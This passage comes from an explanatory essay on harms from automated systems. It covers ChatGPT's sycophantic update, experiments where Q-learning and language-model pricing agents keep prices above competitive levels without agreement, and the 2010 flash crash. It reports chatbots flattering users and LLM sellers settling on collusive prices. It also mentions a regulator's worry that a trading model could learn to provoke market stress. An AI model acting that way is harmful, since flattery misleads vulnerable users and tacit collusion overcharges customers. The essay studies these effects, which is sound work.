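This seems to conflict with the approval that Cheng and colleagues found, possibly because the two experiments made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared ordinary levels of sycophancy with very little, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary levels with even more. People may like roughly the amount they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that all of them favoured the user's leaning, with no significant trend since 2024.

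An average over investment decisions is also weak evidence about people in a mental health crisis. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment would have included about one such person. The estimate doesn't show how many of these people ChatGPT harmed, since some would have been ill anyway. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. Cases like these have led to lawsuits, but they can't show how often the chatbot made things worse.

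### A slip or a choice

OpenAI's published accounts describe an engineering mistake. The company combined changes in an update without predicting their joint effect, and it had no launch test for sycophancy. Its written rules for the model discouraged sycophancy, and it withdrew the update within days.

Employees also described commercial motives. By April 2025, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users who tried the new version were more likely to come back each day. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) quotes someone who worked on GPT-4o as calling the gain in daily users from training on user feedback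 "a 'wow' bump". Low (2025) reposted a longer version of that report in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. In it, people who worked on the model say that engineers kept relying on this feedback although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

A company can also keep offering a flattering model after it learns of the problem. When users complained that GPT-5, which was less agreeable, was cold, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, although the company already knew about its flattery. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available until 2026, when it announced that it would retire the model on 13 February; about 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day, according to Fortune (2026). In December 2025 Altman had told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". OpenAI says it has changed its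 training so that these signals don't become too powerful, and that it balances them against expert review.

Outsiders can measure how much a chatbot flatters people, but they can't tell from that whether the cause was a misjudged reward weight or a decision to accept some harm in return for growth. They would need the company's records of the reward weights, the test results for each candidate version, the staff warnings and their dates, and the reasons for the launch. In OpenAI's case, much of what the public knows beyond the company's own account comes from employees who spoke to reporters, many of them anonymously.

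## How pricing algorithms reach high prices without an agreement

A feed or a chatbot can harm people whatever its competitors do, but a pricing program that sets a high price can lose customers to a cheaper rival. Explaining why a high price lasts therefore requires explaining why the rival doesn't undercut it.

High prices can result from a cartel, in which sellers agree on a price. But sellers can also keep prices high without agreeing or even communicating, as long as each expects the others to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own. Economists call this *tacit collusion*, and it is hard to challenge under antitrust law, which mostly targets agreements.

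### Why a rival might not undercut

Suppose two sellers offer similar but not identical products, and each unit costs 1 to supply. A seller that charges *p* while its rival charges *q* sells 10 − 2*p* + *q* units, so its profit is

profit = (*p* − 1)(10 − 2*p* + *q*)

For any given *q*, this is highest when *p* = 3 + *q*/4. The only price at which neither seller can earn more by changing its own price alone is 4, where each earns 18. This is the *competitive price*, also called the Nash price, which independent rivals would settle on in a single round of competition. It is above cost because the products differ, so a seller doesn't lose every customer by charging slightly more than its rival. Any price above the competitive price is *supracompetitive*.

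Someone who owned both businesses would charge more, because some customers who leave one product move to the other. If both products are priced at *p*, each sells 10 − *p* units, and profit is highest at 5.50, the *joint-monopoly price*. Each business then earns a profit of 20.25.

In a single round, two separate owners could not hold the price at 5.50. If one charges 5.50, the other does best by charging about 4.38, which earns it 22.78 and cuts the first owner's profit to 15.19.

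Over many rounds, an undercutter also has to think about what the rival will do next. Suppose both sellers charge 5.50 until one of them undercuts, and from then on both charge 4. The undercutter gains 2.53 once and loses 2.25 in every later round. How these compare depends on the *discount factor* δ, the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. Undercutting doesn't pay if

2.53 ≤ 2.25 × δ/(1 − δ)

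which is true once δ exceeds about 0.53. This is not a demanding condition. If prices change daily, a seller would have to value tomorrow's profit at barely half of today's before undercutting became worthwhile.

Sellers who aim for a lower price need even less patience:

| Price both charge | Profit each | Profit from the best undercut | Discount factor needed | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
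| 4.50 | 19.25 | 19.53 | 0.18 | 56% |
| 5.00 | 20.00 | 21.13 | 0.36 | 89% |
| 5.50 | 20.25 | 22.78 | 0.53 | 100% |

The last column is an index that economists use to compare experiments. If π is the profit each seller earns, πᴺ the profit at the competitive price and πᴹ the profit at the joint-monopoly price, the *profit gain* is

Δ = (π − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ)

The share of the available gain that sellers get is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. At a price of 5.00 it is already 0.89, so sellers lose little by charging less than the monopoly price.

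The threat works only if the rival notices the undercut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) models this with a probability ρ that the rival detects the undercut. In the example here, the same reasoning raises the discount factor needed at a price of 5.50 to 2.53/(2.53 + 2.25ρ), which is 0.69 if the rival notices half of all undercuts and 0.92 if it notices a tenth. Software that checks competitors' prices all day makes detection almost certain, and it can also respond before the undercutter has earned much.

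Charging 4 forever is also stable, so two sellers who can't talk to each other may never move from 4 to 5.50.

### Learning prices by trial and error

To find out where software would end up, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs compete in simulated markets. They used *Q-learning*, a standard method in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each row is a situation, or *state*, and each column is a price the program could charge. The cell where they meet estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price now and choosing the best prices afterwards. After every round, the program updates the cell it used:

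new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the next state)

The learning rate α determines how quickly new experience replaces old. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, which lets it find better prices. In these experiments, the programs chose every price at random at first, then did so less and less often.

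In the earlier example, high prices can end up with higher values in such a table. With a discount factor of 0.95, charging 5.50 forever alongside a rival who does the same earns 20.25 each period, which is worth 20.25/0.05 = 405 in total. Undercutting the rival once for 22.78 and then earning 18 each period forever is worth 22.78 + 0.95 × 360, or about 365. If a program's estimates come close to these values, it will charge 5.50, even though nobody has told it to cooperate.

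Calvano and colleagues' programs could set any of 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. The programs stored only the previous round's prices, which for two sellers gives 225 states and 3,375 cells, one for each price in each state. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and considered a session finished once each program's highest-rated price in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds.

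The programs' behavior stabilized in almost every session, and they consistently charged prices above the competitive level. The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% depending on the settings, and about 85% in the experiment the researchers examined most closely. Prices rarely reached the monopoly level. With three or four sellers, the gain was smaller but still substantial.

The researchers then forced one of the trained programs to cut its price. The other program responded by cutting its own, and after a limited period both gradually returned to their earlier prices. This punishment is milder than the permanent one in the example, but it follows the same logic. The programs had learned it without being instructed to collude and without communicating except through their prices.

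### Collusion or a failure to learn

A program may also charge too much because it learned badly and never discovered that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning programs restricted output, and so raised prices, most when they were short-sighted and had no memory. A program without memory can't punish a rival for undercutting, so tacit collusion can't explain that result.

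Customers pay the same either way, but the difference affects how long the high prices will last. An owner would probably replace a program that kept missing easy profits, but has no reason to change one that already earns nearly as much as it can against its rival.

Calvano and colleagues therefore calculated the best possible reply to each program's final strategy. In their main experiment, both programs were playing that reply in about half of the sessions, and on average they gave up only 0.2% of their possible profit. The researchers also lowered the discount factor, so that the programs put less weight on future profit. At 0.35, the profit gain fell from more than 80% to 16%, and rounding the competitive price up to the nearest allowed price could by itself account for a gain of about 12%. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since they calculate that permanent punishment could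 sustain the monopoly price in their market only if the discount factor were above about 0.40.

At still lower discount factors, however, the gain rose slightly, which the theory doesn't predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect that very impatient programs learn less well. If so, poor learning explains some high prices, though probably not most of those in the main experiment.

Other researchers doubt that pricing programs learn to collude. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, reviews several studies in which prices looked collusive because the programs had not explored enough. Lee also cites Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, who found that the outcome depends on whether a program learns from the profits that other prices would have earned. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, reply that the programs in an earlier version of Asker, Fershtman and Pakes's work explored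 mechanically, and that programs which explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. Both sides may be right about the programs they studied, but outsiders usually can't tell which findings apply to a given firm, because firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works.

Different learning methods can also lead to very different prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) made seven standard learning programs, not including Q-learning, compete in pairs for ten million rounds. The products were identical and the cheaper seller took the whole market, so undercutting was especially tempting. Of the 21 pairings that did not involve a method called UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price. UCB rates options more favorably when it has rarely tried them, and two copies of it stayed close to the highest price allowed.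 This looks much more like bad learning than collusion, because either seller could have gained a lot by changing its strategy.

Training time is a more practical objection. With typical settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take 97 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour. The researchers answer that prices start to rise much earlier, and that they chose slow learners to show what was possible in principle. But they accept that the time scale is an open question.

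### German petrol stations

Simulations can't show whether any of this happens in real markets, which is the main reason the study of German petrol stations is valuable. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), the published version of that study, had to overcome the problem that stations do not announce when they start using pricing software.

Two members of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a shorter article with the same main title, explain how they worked around it. They looked for sudden changes in four aspects of each station's behaviour:

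- how many times a day it changed its price
- how quickly it responded to competitors
- how strongly it reacted to changes in the price of crude oil
- how strongly it reacted to local weather

The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, which fits the software's arrival that year.

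Comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading, because stations may adopt the software when they already expect better margins. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign of support from its headquarters, perhaps through subsidies. They then estimated how the adoption explained by this support affected margins. The method assumes that headquarters affected margins only through the software. If a brand introduced other pricing changes at the same time, the estimate would wrongly include their effects.

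Adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher when all of them had adopted than when none had. A margin is the difference between price and cost, so the percentage increase at the pump was much smaller. Clark and Ershov note that other researchers have found margin increases of similar size when petrol stations coordinate their prices.

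Margins rose only at stations with local competitors, according to the study's abstract, which Harrington quotes. If the software had raised margins by predicting demand better, it should have helped stations without local competitors too. Once every station in a market had adopted the software, each also became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, while its response to price increases did not change. One would expect this behavior from sellers who were deterring undercutting. Germany makes petrol stations disclose their prices, so the software could detect every undercut.

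The study can't show that the programs learned on their own to collude, because the researchers didn't know which software each station used. If competing stations bought the same product, its supplier could have coordinated their prices, as tenants in the United States have alleged of the rent-setting company RealPage. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the petrol brands or software firms. The evidence is fairly strong that joint adoption softened competition, but weaker on how it did so.

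### Giving the job to a language model

Language models like those behind chatbots largely avoid the problem of training time, because their developers have already trained them. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, updated 2026) tested whether such models would also charge high prices.

GPT-4 set the price for each of two sellers in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues used. Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round, each model received its costs, up to 100 rounds of market history, and the plans and insights it had written in the previous round. The instructions didn't mention collusion or that the competitor was also a computer.

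The researchers compared two prompts. Both told the model to make maximizing long-run profit its top priority and to explore different strategies. One added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and reminded the model that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

In 21 runs with each prompt, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The prompt about profitability led to much higher prices, some of them above the monopoly price, and total profits close to the monopoly level. The other prompt's reminder about lower prices gave the models no new information, since models with either prompt always answered, when asked, that a lower price would sell more. A shopkeeper could easily write either prompt without intending to avoid competition.

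The models' written plans suggest one reason for the high prices. Some plans included warnings against starting a price war, and these were more common with the prompt about profitability. A model's stated reasons may not be what drives its choices, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the plans affected prices. They returned to an early round of a finished run, erased the model's notes, inserted a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the model set the price again. Over 3,024 such trials, prices rose by about 5% of the difference between the monopoly price and cost. Inserting sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. The plans therefore affect prices, but only modestly, and they probably explain only part of the gap.

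The models may not have punished each other enough to make undercutting unprofitable. With the prompt about profitability, if a competitor's price was 10 cents lower in one round, the model's own price tended to be about one cent lower in the next. With the other prompt, it tended to be about a fifth of a cent lower. Fish and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with reward and punishment, and the effects last several rounds, but the response seems too mild to deter a determined undercutter. The models may have kept prices high because they wrongly predicted that undercutting would start a price war.

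When the researchers gave the two prompts to opposing sellers, the model with the reminder about lower prices charged less and earned more. An owner who noticed this might rewrite the prompt, which would tend to push the high price down. Experiments with fixed prompts can't capture this effect.

The problem persists with newer models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the prompt about profitability. The average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Profits work out to about 43% on Calvano and colleagues' index, where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit.

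### When the sellers are not alike

Most of these experiments pair identical programs, but real competitors may differ in their goals, data and software. Keppo and colleagues tested such differences using a version of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that anyone can download. They told each model how much to value future profits, with a discount factor of 0.95 for patient sellers and 0 for impatient ones. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds each time.

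Two impatient sellers charged the competitive price, while two patient ones charged 22% more. When only one was impatient, prices were 10% above the competitive level. When both were patient but one couldn't see the other's past prices, prices were 7% above it. Both changes weakened collusion, as the theory predicts. But the theory also implies that collusion is impossible with a completely impatient seller, so something else must have kept prices above the competitive level when one seller was impatient.

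Keppo and colleagues also report that adding sellers breaks up collusion, with prices only 3% above the competitive level when there were five. But they measure every result against the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. With the same demand and costs, Lee calculates a competitive price of 1.33 for four sellers, compared with 1.47 for two. The same formula gives about 1.37 for three sellers and 1.31 for five, so the five-seller prices were considerably more than 3% above the competitive level for five sellers.

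| Patient sellers | Average price | Increase over the two-seller competitive price | Increase over the competitive price for that number of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| Three | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| Four | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| Five | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

By the more suitable measure, four sellers priced as far above the competitive level as two did, and three sellers reached their monopoly price. Five sellers never settled on a stable price. The figure for them is the average of the lowest price in the final round, so it may understate what most customers would have paid. Adding competitors did not restore competition here, though it probably does help.

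When the language model was paired with a Q-learning program, prices stayed within 8% of the competitive level and never settled, but pairing it with a smaller version of itself barely changed the final price.

The title of Keppo and colleagues' paper calls collusion fragile, which fits their DeepSeek results better than their check with GPT-5-mini. Two patient copies of GPT-5-mini charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price of 1.92. The average fell to 2.00 when one seller was made impatient and to 2.09 when one seller couldn't see its competitor's prices, both still above the monopoly price. Explicitly telling two patient copies to avoid collusion lowered their price to 1.04, close to cost, but sellers have little reason to give that instruction.

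Lee's October 2026 study is the most informative about markets that mix models from different companies. Each market had four sellers, and the models were the cheapest current versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, set to as little reasoning as each company allowed. Lee tested markets where all four sellers used the same model, where two sellers used one model and two used another, and where each seller used a different model. Each of the 11 combinations was run 20 times, for 200 rounds per run.

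The models behaved very differently from one another, even when each competed only against copies of itself. The average profit gain was 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini, 24% for DeepSeek and −15% for GPT. The GPT sellers charged so much that they lost too many customers. Their average price was 2.62, above the monopoly price of 2.05, so customers did not benefit.

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The average gain was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Markets that combined Gemini and Claude had the highest gain, at 92%, while those with all four models had a gain of only 2%. Lee's explanation for the 92% is that Gemini always opened at 3.00, higher than the other models' average, and stopped lowering its price while it was still high, and that Claude then stopped too. Each combination was run only 20 times,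 so the evidence for most individual pairings is weak. Larger models may also behave differently.

In markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini kept the price up but DeepSeek gained more from it. Gemini charged an average of 1.85 and DeepSeek 1.79, and this six-cent difference was enough to give each DeepSeek seller a profit gain of 87%, compared with 59% for each Gemini seller. Comparing profits would therefore misidentify the seller responsible for the high price.

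Lee also found that, after the first 30 rounds, when one seller newly undercut another, Gemini responded with a price cut in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude only 18%. Yet a seller who dropped to 1.50 while the other three stayed at the monopoly price would have raised its own profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round. In four of the 20 markets where all sellers used Gemini, every seller stayed at 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the models described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

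Lee calls these outcomes collusion, and Fish and colleagues use the term for any supracompetitive result that learning programs reach without human design. Calvano and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a scheme of rewards and punishments. Some of Lee's markets probably don't meet it, since their prices seem to have stayed high because the models stopped searching for more profitable ones.

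How a seller sets up a model can matter as much as which model it uses. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, models that received the full price history, including the competitor's prices, and chose a single price each round could keep prices high even when the products were identical. When models instead received a summary of their own past profits and assigned probabilities to a range of prices every 25 or 50 rounds, copies competing with each other moved towards the competitive price. This more competitive set-up also queries the model less often, so a seller might choose it just to cut its computing bill.

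## How trading algorithms produce a flash crash

Trading software can cause a *flash crash*, in which a market price falls far below its usual level within minutes and then recovers. This harm happens much faster than the harm from pricing software, which can keep petrol expensive for months.

### How one large sale moves a price

An exchange keeps an *order book*, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. A market is *liquid* if people can trade large amounts quickly without moving the price much. *Market makers* provide some of this liquidity by offering both to buy and to sell throughout the day. They earn the small difference between the two prices and try not to hold much of what they trade for long. An *execution algorithm* splits a large order into many small ones so that it doesn't use up too many of the offers in the book at once.

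The E-mini, the share-index future at the centre of the 2010 crash, trades in steps of 0.25 index points. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reports that early that May the order book typically held about 500 contracts at the best price on each side. Suppose buyers want 500 contracts at 1,100.00, 500 at 1,099.75 and 500 at 1,099.50. Selling 1,200 at once uses up the first two groups and part of the third, and the price falls by half a point, or about 0.05%. If buyers want only 50 contracts at each step, the same sale pushes the price down by 5.75 points, or about 0.5%. The effect of a sale therefore depends heavily on how many contracts buyers want near the current price, and that number can change within seconds.

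### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint staff report on the crash that autumn. It didn't name the investor who sold the 75,000 contracts, but journalists identified the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed. In New York time, the main events were as follows:

- *Before 2:32 p.m.* Investors were worried that Greece would default on its debts, and the S&P 500 had already fallen by about 3%. Prices were unusually volatile and buyers were becoming scarce.
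- *2:32.* Waddell & Reed's program began to sell at its set rate of 9% of the previous minute's volume.
- *2:32 to 2:41.* High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a second, bought some of the contracts. So did longer-term investors and arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought futures and sold the matching shares or funds, which spread the selling to the stock market.
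- *2:41 to 2:45.* Fast traders began to sell what they had bought, and prices fell steeply. In one period of 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.
- *2:45:28.* Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained in the E-mini book, under 1% of the level that morning. The exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds.
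- *2:45:33.* Trading resumed, and the price soon started to rise. By 3:08 it was almost back to where it had been before the drop.

The most extreme prices were in individual shares, some after the E-mini had begun to recover. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then returned to $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000. Many of the sellers were ordinary customers with *stop-loss orders*, which tell a broker to sell once a price drops to a set level. These orders limit losses in a gradual decline, but in a market without buyers they can result in sales at almost any price.

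Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but a sale at half the 2:40 price stood because 50% was below the cut-off.

### Why the program sold faster as buyers disappeared

Waddell & Reed's program used volume as a proxy for how much selling the market could absorb. This is sensible on an ordinary day because a busy market usually has many buyers. But volume also rises when fast traders repeatedly trade the same contracts with each other.

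If 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 900 in the next. If volume rises to 30,000, it sells 2,700. It sells more even if the extra volume is just the same few contracts changing hands repeatedly, with no new investor who wants to keep them.

The program's own sales can also add to the volume it measures. Suppose other people trade *B* contracts a minute for unrelated reasons, and each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within the minute, counting the original sale. If volume in one minute is *V*, then volume in the next is

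*V*′ = *B* + 0.09*mV*

With *B* at 10,000, volume eventually settles at 10,000/(1 − 0.09*m*), provided that *m* is small enough.

| Times each contract changes hands | Market volume per minute | Program's sales per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,989 | 989 |
| 4 | 15,625 | 1,406 |
| 8 | 35,714 | 3,214 |
| 12 | Keeps growing | Keep growing |

Once each contract the program sells changes hands more than about 11 times, one minute's sales create enough volume to trigger even larger sales in the next. The real market was more complicated, because frightened investors also added to the volume. But the joint report describes the same basic problem, with the program selling faster before the market had absorbed its earlier sales.

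The program sold about 35,000 contracts in its first 13 minutes, or roughly 2,700 a minute. On the three previous days, average volume was about 5,900 contracts a minute. At that volume, the program would have sold about 530 a minute under its 9% rule, and the whole order would have taken around two hours and twenty minutes instead of about twenty minutes.

Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, estimate how far prices should have fallen based on the order's size alone. They measured how much large investors' orders moved the prices of individual US shares, then scaled the result up to the whole market. Their formula predicts a fall of 0.61%, but prices actually fell 5.12%. A more conventional calculation, which assumes that selling 1% of a market lowers its price by 1%, predicts a fall of only 0.03%.

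Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that the speed of the sale explains much of the remaining gap. Investors had sold similar amounts twice in the preceding months, but over five or six hours. The 2010 sale was about fifteen times faster, which in one of their models makes its temporary effect on the price fifteen times larger. That would imply a fall of about 9%, more than actually occurred, so their explanation is plausible but far from precise.

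In this model, traders take very fast selling as a sign that terrible news is coming, and the price recovers when none arrives. That would help to explain why the price rose after the pause even though the program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, faster than before. The sale can't have been enough to cause a crash by itself, since the market absorbed more than half of it once buyers had come back.

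### What the fast traders did

Many people blamed high-frequency traders for abandoning the market. To test this, Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential records that identified the buyer and seller in every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. Using only data from the three days before the crash, they selected from more than 15,000 accounts those that bought and sold all day while holding few contracts. They called the 16 most active of these High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers.

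During the price fall, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, so others had to hold the difference. The High Frequency Traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500. Most of the rest went to other traders, probably including many arbitrageurs. Shortly before the pause, the High Frequency Traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had accumulated, just as the price dropped sharply again.

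Kirilenko and colleagues then examined how each group's holdings changed, second by second, as prices moved. They found that this relationship was significantly different during the crash for the Market Makers, but found little evidence of a change for the High Frequency Traders, who apparently traded as they did on other days.

In their everyday trading, however, High Frequency Traders did not behave like traditional market makers. On the three days before the crash, they accounted for about 34% of *aggressive* selling, in which the seller accepts an existing offer to buy rather than waiting for a buyer. Their share was 55% for the last 100 contracts before the price dropped a step, and 15% just after the drop. They were quick to sell to buyers whose offers were about to be too high, and they did the same on 6 May.

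The fast traders probably didn't need to do anything unusual to make the crash worse. They were willing to hold a few thousand contracts for a short time, which was enough on most days but not when one investor was selling 75,000. The E-mini also had no official market makers with a duty to keep buying.

This conclusion warrants caution. The price fall lasted only 13 minutes, so a real change in behaviour could have escaped the statistical test. The records also cover only completed trades, so they can't show how many offers the fast traders withdrew. And the study is not independent support for the regulators' account, because their joint report relied partly on an early version of the study, and several of its authors had worked for the CFTC.

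The arbitrageurs may have mattered as much as the fast traders. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* presents suggestive evidence that arbitrage between the futures and stock markets broke down. Arbitrage normally lets a futures seller indirectly reach buyers in both markets, so when it fails, the seller depends on whoever is buying futures. By the paper's estimate, the breakdown started about a minute before the pause and lasted until 2:53.

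It is also unclear whether the five-second pause ended the crash, though people usually assume it did. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a third paper titled *The Flash Crash*, found that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund arrived later and later after the fall began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled as late, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have stayed away because they couldn't trust the data, and returned when they knew which prices were old. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the delay may just have been a symptom of very heavy trading.

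### The dispute over Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a futures trader who worked partly from home in west London. The US authorities accused him of *spoofing*, which means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, to give other traders a false impression of supply or demand.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) describes one program Sarao used, which typically placed five large sell orders at different prices, all a little above the best price on offer. When the market moved, the program moved the orders too, usually within half a second, so that nobody was likely to accept them. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling and lowered their prices. Sarao, who had already sold contracts at the higher price, could then buy them back for less.

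Sarao switched this program on about 14 times on 6 May 2010. While it was active, its orders averaged over 20% of the sell side of the order book. According to the CFTC (2015), the program ran continuously for more than two hours just before the crash and put close to $200 million of downward pressure on the price.

Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and admitted making at least $12.9 million unlawfully between 2009 and 2014. The spoofing count concerned a single morning in March 2014, and the plea agreement's account of the facts does not attribute the crash to Sarao. In the proposed order settling the civil case, however, Sarao admitted manipulating the E-mini price on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010, according to the CFTC (2016). Sarao also admitted the allegations in the CFTC's original complaint, including that the spoofing contributed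 to market conditions that led to the crash.

This is weaker evidence about the crash than it may seem. Sarao knew what his orders were for, but had no special knowledge of how much they moved the market. He also had good reason to settle, since the original 22 criminal charges carried a combined maximum of 380 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after he had spent four months in a London jail and helped the government identify other cheats.

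Aldrich and colleagues tried to measure the effect of such orders directly, using every change to the E-mini order book. They found far more sell orders than buy orders before the crash, mostly at prices some way from the best offer, which fits Sarao's method. They also checked whether such imbalances predicted price changes over the next five seconds, on 34 days in 2010 and 2011. An extra 2,400 contracts, the typical size of Sarao's layered orders, lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent), while the price fell by about 500 basis points in the crash.

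That estimate, less than a hundredth of the smallest step by which the E-mini price can move, seems too low for Sarao's spoofing. The plea agreement attributes at least $9.7 million of profit to the layering program, or about $2,600 for each time Sarao switched it on. Either well-timed spoofing moves the price more than the average imbalance does, or Sarao would have made much of the money without it. But the E-mini fell by more than 200 steps on 6 May, so even if the spoofing moved the price by several steps, its direct effect was a small part of the crash.

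An indirect effect is harder to rule out. Some trading programs may have monitored the deeper parts of the order book and stopped buying because of imbalances there. Aldrich and colleagues accept that nobody can disprove this afterwards, but they found similar imbalances on several other days in late April and early May, when there was no crash. Sarao had used the layering program on at least three such days, including the two just before 6 May.

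Aldrich and colleagues therefore think it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash, and add that neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen such an effect. They think the regulators' original explanation is enough: a fast and very large sale in a market where traders were already nervous. Prosecutors also claimed less than many headlines did. The criminal complaint, as reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, describes Sarao as contributing to an imbalance that was only one of several causes.

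The exchange operator, CME Group, disagreed with both explanations. After Sarao's arrest, it repeated its view that the futures market had not caused the crash, and said that regulators had concluded the same (CME Group, 2015). This is hard to reconcile with the joint report, which starts its account with a futures sale. CME also runs the futures market. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, summarized the report better when it came out, saying that "there was no one culprit" (*Crash Cart*, 2010).

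### Knight Capital's faulty software

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a large American broker and market maker, disrupted the market almost entirely by itself. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had written new code for the system that sent customers' orders to exchanges, but a technician failed to copy the code to one of eight servers. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using years earlier. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, so when the market opened, the eighth server started running the old function again.

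The old function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had filled a customer's request. But Knight had moved the code that tracked how much had been filled, and had not retested the function. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the server made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Knight lost over $460 million, and the SEC later penalized the firm under its market access rules.

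Other investors were affected too, since the prices of some stocks moved by more than 10%. Knight could have prevented almost all of the harm by updating the eighth server or by switching the system off within a minute, even if its competitors had behaved exactly as they did.

The crash of 6 May 2010 has no equivalent repair. Waddell & Reed's program followed its instructions, and the fast traders' programs seem to have worked as usual. A slower sale would probably have avoided that crash, but the market would still have been short of buyers when the next large seller arrived. In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the chance of another flash crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up liquidity to slower, long-term traders, a ratio that no single firm controls.

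### Later crashes and the use of AI

Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that flash events may be part of a "new normal", and point to the market for US government bonds on 15 October 2014. That morning, the yield on ten-year bonds fell about 0.16 percentage points and rebounded within 12 minutes, without any obvious news. Bond prices rise when yields fall, so this was a flash crash in reverse. A joint report by US authorities in 2015 found no single cause. As in 2010, trading volume was very high while the order book was unusually thin, so a program that used volume to measure liquidity would again have greatly overestimated it.

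None of these events required software that learns. Waddell & Reed's program followed a simple fixed rule, and Knight's ran old code. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the British financial system, warned that firms using more advanced AI could take similar positions if their models or data were similar, and then all sell at once under stress. It also raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely.

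The first risk extends what happened in 2010, when many separate programs reacted to the same falling price. The second would be new, because nobody in 2010 seems to have used a program that had learned to profit from a crash. It may also be hard to detect. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that brings together central banks and regulators, reported that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring how financial firms use AI.

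## Which label each case receives

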